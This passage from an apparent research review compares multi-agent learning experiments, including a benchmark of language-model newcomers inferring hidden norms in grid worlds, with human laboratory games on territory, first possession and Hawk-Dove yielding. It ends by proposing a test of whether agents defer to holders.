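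The reply is also weaker for property than for berry colors, because agents can settle only on rules about things they can perceive, and the designers decide what those are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents could arrive at a property rule because the map showed who owned each square and the list of candidate rules included property rules. These experiments therefore support the claim that a group can converge on one of several rules, but not that it would come up with ownership unaided.

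Designers of language-model agents sometimes go further and state the rules in each agent's instructions, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026). The agents there don't have to discover the rules, only decide whether to obey them and whom to report for breaking them. The simplest mechanism removes any agent that another reports, and the removed agent earns nothing from then on.

### A newcomer in NormGym

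*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can discover a rule that nobody has told it. A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine scripted agents. It has a simple task with two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. The community also has one hidden rule from a set of 50. The researchers made the rules arbitrary so that language models could not recall them from their training data.

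The newcomer can physically break the rule, but it loses 20 points each time it does, which cancels the reward for the whole task. A red X also appears on any offender for one step. At least one scripted agent ignores the rule, so the newcomer may see others break it. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at each step a language model writes down its current guess.

The researchers then freeze the model's last guess and test it in three new episodes on the same layout and three on an unfamiliar one. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

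The rules fall into four families, which govern which places agents may enter, how and when they may move, how they queue, and how they share resources. The last family, called allocation, has 11 rules and most closely resembles property rules. Two limit a zone to one or two occupants at a time, and another lets only members of the same group share a zone. Six assign doors or seating areas to groups, and two fix the order in which agents fill the seats.

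A limit of one occupant protects the agent already in the zone, but only until it leaves. The seating rules resemble territory more closely, since an orange agent must stay out of the green group's area even if every chair there is empty. But the community assigns these areas to groups, and no agent acquires one by arriving first. None of the 50 rules reserves a chair for an agent that has briefly left.

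Occupants need some protection in this world because an agent that walks into an occupied cell takes it and pushes the other agent out. Unless a rule forbids this, the intruder receives only a 5-point collision penalty.

The table shows the percentage of successful tests for the main agents. DQN is the deep Q-network method that Perolat and colleagues used in 2017. Here it was trained from scratch for a million steps on each rule.

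| Agent | All rules, same layout | All rules, new layout | Allocation, same layout | Allocation, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 30.3 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 48.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| DQN, convolutional network | 12.7 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| DQN, simpler network | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
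| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| Best human result per rule | 88.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

Three other small open models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, almost never succeeded. The human figures cover 25 of the rules and use the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the tests but not how well an average person does. The allocation scores come from only 33 tests per layout, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 in allocation is six tests.

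GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. A newcomer that learned a property rule this way would have to steal and be punished before it learned the rule against stealing.

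Claude Opus 5 also inferred rules that did not exist, including false boundaries like those the Bayesian learner inferred. Li and colleagues classed 43 percent of the rules in its final guesses as spurious additions, and 41 percent of those concerned zones or regions. In one café, it correctly described how agents queued but wrongly added that they had to keep out of areas around the queue.

The reinforcement learners responded to punishment mainly by doing less. Agents trained without penalties for violations and collisions completed nearly all their tasks on the familiar layout but seldom obeyed the rule. Agents trained with the penalties completed no more than 16 percent of their tasks and waited on about 55 percent of steps. In about a fifth of the tests, they did nothing but wait. Requiring agents to finish the task helps keep researchers from concluding that an agent has learned who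 may sit in a forbidden seating area when it stayed out only because it never left the entrance.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly, by training a small language model on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. Its success rate started at 0 and rose highest, to 13.7 percent, when it practiced both choosing permitted actions and judging whether others' moves broke the rule. Even then, it barely revised its guesses after watching others.

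### When nobody is there to punish

Köster and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents still hold back when nobody can punish them. They took agents out of training at various stages and put each one alone in a room with a single berry for 30 steps. The agents could not learn during the test. Those trained with the taboos still avoided the forbidden berries, including the harmless one. They gave up an immediate reward with no punisher present, which none of the apple or wall experiments has shown so clearly. However, the berry belonged to nobody, and the agents may simply have formed a habit of avoiding a color.

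The test also doesn't show how long the habit would last if the agents kept learning. Results from Vinitsky and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would last. Their main experiments stop training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, while the agents keep learning how to act. When the researchers kept training the classifier in Clean Up, the group's return rose sharply and then fell back. One possible explanation is that once agents stop committing an offense, nobody punishes it, so the classifier stops classifying it as an offense and the behavior returns. Another is that agents kept zapping cooperative workers by accident, and the classifier learned to classify cooperation as an offense. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

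Agents built to obey rules can pass on some rules by example alone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced aging agents with novices and found that a ban on overharvesting persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations, such as cleaning the river, disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because novices had fewer chances to see anyone fulfill them.

None of these researchers turned off the punishment after agents had learned a rule and then continued training. In the berry game, the taboo on the harmless berry might then last quite a while, because permitted berries are plentiful and worth just as much. An agent that broke the taboo would gain little more than a shorter walk. It would gain much more by taking an absent owner's ripe apples when the rest of the orchard was bare.

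## People in foraging games with territory

Researchers ran games like the commons game with people more than ten years before Perolat and colleagues put learning agents into one. The players move figures around a shared map and are paid in cash for what they collect. Some of these experiments record whether a latecomer gives way to whoever came first, which cannot be determined from the scores of trained agents.

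### Dividing a field by talking

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) had groups harvest a resource that grew back in real time and stayed open to everyone for three rounds. Groups that could not talk used it up quickly every time. When players could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Players who had already been in an experiment with private plots made effective rules sooner, but they copied the plots they knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well and invented a wider variety of rules.

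*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) apparently describes the earlier experiment. In it, 165 students played in 33 groups of five. Each group shared a field of 20 by 50 squares, and half the squares held a token worth one cent. An empty square was more likely to refill if more of its eight neighbors held tokens, and it never refilled if none did. Players could not communicate. In the first round every group stripped the field, on average after 82 seconds. Each player collected about 180 tokens, a third of what a slow, steady harvest would have brought.

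In the second round, 18 groups played with private plots. The experimenters imposed the plots on nine groups, and in the other nine a majority paid for them. Lines on the screen marked off a fifth of the field for each player. Players could still cross the lines and take tokens, but each token they took carried a 10 percent chance that the computer would catch them. The first fine was 5 tokens, the second 10, and every later one 15. A stolen token was therefore worth, on average, half a token to a player with no fines, nothing to a player with one, and minus half a token to a player with two or more.

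Groups that voted for the plots collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in groups that voted against them, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. Imposed plots worked about as well. The average player stole about 16 tokens, mostly from squares just across the border, and players stole more when the neighbor's plot was fuller than their own. The computer caught 20 players more than twice, although by then stealing was costing them money.

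Three in ten players never stole anything. This is weak evidence that they respected other players' plots, because a token on a player's own plot was worth a full cent and a stolen one was worth at most half a cent on average. The experimenters also drew the borders, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did for their rule-learning agents, so no player had gained a plot by getting there first.

Janssen and colleagues then removed the lines and fines for a third round, and most of the restraint disappeared. The experiments in which agents learned rules from punishment did not include a round like this. Groups that had chosen plots collected 1,002 tokens in total, down from 1,390 with the plots and only slightly more than the 892 in the first round. Where the experimenters had imposed the plots, the improvement over the first round was not statistically significant. Players who had voted for plots kept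 harvesting slowly, and those who had voted against them took the tokens left behind.

### The first to arrive

DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, let players forage for food and fight over it. In one version the food was spread evenly over the map, and in the other it grew in patches. With patches, the player who arrived first was more likely to win. With evenly spread food, damaging fights were rare and arriving first brought no advantage. The pattern fits Brown's idea of economic defendability.

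DeScioli and Wilson call this an ownership convention, but it is a convention only if holders win because latecomers back off, rather than because holders beat them in fights. Players who reach a patch quickly may also be better fighters. Kummer ruled out this explanation in his baboons by reversing which male came first.

A later virtual world varied the value of the food but did not include possession. Wilson, Brosnan and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent differences in a virtual world model of ape societies*, had 96 people forage in eight groups of twelve. Four groups had plenty of valuable fruit in two groves, and the other four lived mainly on grass that grew all over the map. Both conditions had the same total amount of food. An outsider, called a pirate, came to eat the fruit. The fruit groups attacked it 146 times and the grass groups 56 times, although attacking alone carried a heavy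 penalty.

The fruit groups also split into a northern and a southern party, each living by its own grove, because each grove held half the fruit and walking between them took 22 percent of the day. The players were not defending territory, since the rules made it impossible to keep anyone away from a tree, although a map of their movements would look like two territories.

### Whoever strikes first

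Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, measured yielding without fighting. They took the idea from whalers, who had no court at sea to settle who owned a whale. British crews off Greenland held that a whale belonged to a boat only while a line connected the two. American crews hunting sperm whales, which could drag a boat under, let the first harpooner keep the claim after the whale broke loose, as long as the boat stayed in pursuit.

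In the experiment, 144 students hunted moving circles in 24 groups of six. In the first two versions of the game, a circle was worth a dollar. Players caught circles by throwing lines, which cost 10 cents each. A player who hit a circle needed five seconds to pull it in, and the pull succeeded 75 percent of the time if the circle was slow. During those five seconds, any other player in range could throw a line at the same circle. If both players succeeded, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost.

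Joining in earns the second player money in the short run. If both players have a 75 percent chance, the second can expect about 33 cents, or 23 after paying for the line, while the first player's expected return drops from 75 cents to 33. The first player has no weapon and can't respond immediately, though he can do the same to the intruder later. So a player who sees a circle on someone else's line and leaves it alone gives up money, at least if no free circle is near.

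Only some groups learned to hold back. Among the six groups that hunted slow prey in the first version, three averaged 1.8 extra strikes per three-minute period toward the end, and the other three averaged 8. In each of the three orderly groups, someone proposed a rule in the chat window soon after the group formed, and others agreed. One player summarized the rule as "first tag first serve". None of the six groups that hunted faster prey became as orderly.

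Wilson and colleagues then grouped players by how many extra strikes they made. Twelve students at a time played in pairs, and the researchers put the three pairs with the fewest extra strikes into one group and the other three pairs into another. Over six periods, the low-strike groups made 9.3 extra strikes on average, compared with 29.3 in the high-strike groups. With only six groups of each kind, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers switched to faster prey without warning, extra strikes began to rise again in three of the six low-strike groups, and one player pleaded with the others to keep to the old rules.

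The game included a counterpart to the paint in the Territory games. For an extra 10 cents, a player could buy a line that colored the circle, so that others could see who had hit it first even after it escaped. Most players in the orderly groups did not buy it. In five of the six polite groups, more than 80 percent of the strikes that did not interfere with another player's catch fit the British rule, under which a loose whale is free for anyone. No one in the three orderly groups of the first version ever gave a catch or money to another player, such as the one who had hit the circle first. These players respected a claim while its holder was attached to the prey, but generally not afterward.

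### Possession by lottery

Skill played a part in the whaling game because the first striker was whoever got there first. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) removed skill by having a computer choose the holder at random. Its 474 participants played the Hawk-Dove game for 30 rounds in groups of six, with a new random partner each round. Each pair played for 50 tokens. If one player fought and the other yielded, the fighter got all 50. If both fought, each lost 25, and if both yielded, each got 15.

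Before each round, one member of the pair received the tokens. In some sessions the computer assigned them at random, and in others the players competed for them in a treasure hunt or a tedious task with on-screen sliders. In two control versions, the players received only the label "red" or "blue", and the tokens belonged to nobody. The payoffs were the same for holders and intruders throughout. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

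| What set the two players apart | Holder fought | Intruder fought |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens won in the slider task | 73% | 32% |
| Tokens won in the treasure hunt | 67% | 42% |
| Tokens given by lot | 57% | 36% |
| Color won in the treasure hunt | 61% | 31% |
| Color given by lot | 54% | 52% |

In the last row, the "holder" is the color that prevailed more often in a group's first ten rounds. Players there barely used the labels, although a rule like "red fights, blue yields" would have raised everyone's average. When one player held the tokens, the Bourgeois pattern appeared, and the reverse rule never took over. Holders defended tokens they had won more often than those they had received by luck. A color won in a contest worked nearly as well as possession, so part of the effect comes from having earned something.

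With these payoffs, an intruder gains by yielding only if the holder fights more than 58 percent of the time. Holders who had received their tokens by lot fought about that often, so intruders had little to lose by fighting, yet they yielded in almost two thirds of cases. The rates are too rough to prove that these intruders were deferring to a claim rather than a threat. Fabbri and colleagues mention better evidence from other experiments, in which one person can take money from another who cannot respond, and many people still leave some of it.

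### What a test for agents would need

Each of these experiments covers a different part of the problem.

| Experiment | Who holds first | What the researchers varied | Measure of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues, private plots | the player assigned the plot | plots chosen, imposed or absent | tokens stolen |
| DeScioli and Wilson, food patches | the first to arrive | layout of the food | who won |
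| Wilson and colleagues, whaling | the first to strike | difficulty of the prey | extra strikes |
| Fabbri and colleagues, Hawk-Dove | the winner of a lottery or contest | how the holder got the tokens | intruders who yielded |
| Commons game with one armed agent | the armed agent | which agent had the beam | none, only harvests and movements |
| Territory games, Rooms map | the player who starts in the room | type of stranger | none, only returns |

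Only the Hawk-Dove experiment assigned possession at random and counted how often intruders yielded, but it had no map and kept the prize at 50 tokens. Raising the prize above the cost of a fight would help show why intruders yield. Those who only weigh the risk should then stop yielding, while those who follow a rule about ownership might continue for some time.

A few changes to the commons game could produce the missing map. An experimenter would randomly choose one of two equally armed agents to start in a patch, let the other approach, and count how often the newcomer turned away before either fired. They would then reverse the roles, as Kummer did, and vary the number of apples at stake.

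The human results are a poor guide to what agents would do in the same game. People read instructions before they start, and Fabbri and colleagues also had their participants answer questions about the rules. People can propose a rule in words and have it accepted within minutes, whereas the agents of 2017 needed hundreds of episodes to find a use for their beam. People also have a lifetime's experience of property. Fabbri and colleagues concede that their students' upbringing may have taught them to favor owners, though they cite studies of young children suggesting the tendency is partly innate.

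Foley and colleagues' simple reinforcement learners had no such background, and when they met at random they were as likely to settle on the reverse rule as on the Bourgeois rule. The people in the human experiment therefore probably brought their consistent preference for owners with them.

A test on agents would need many more separate training runs than the one or three per map in the Melting Pot studies. If each run is equally likely to settle on either rule, three runs will all favor owners one time in eight, which a researcher could easily mistake for a general tendency. With ten runs, the probability that all favor owners falls to about one in a thousand.
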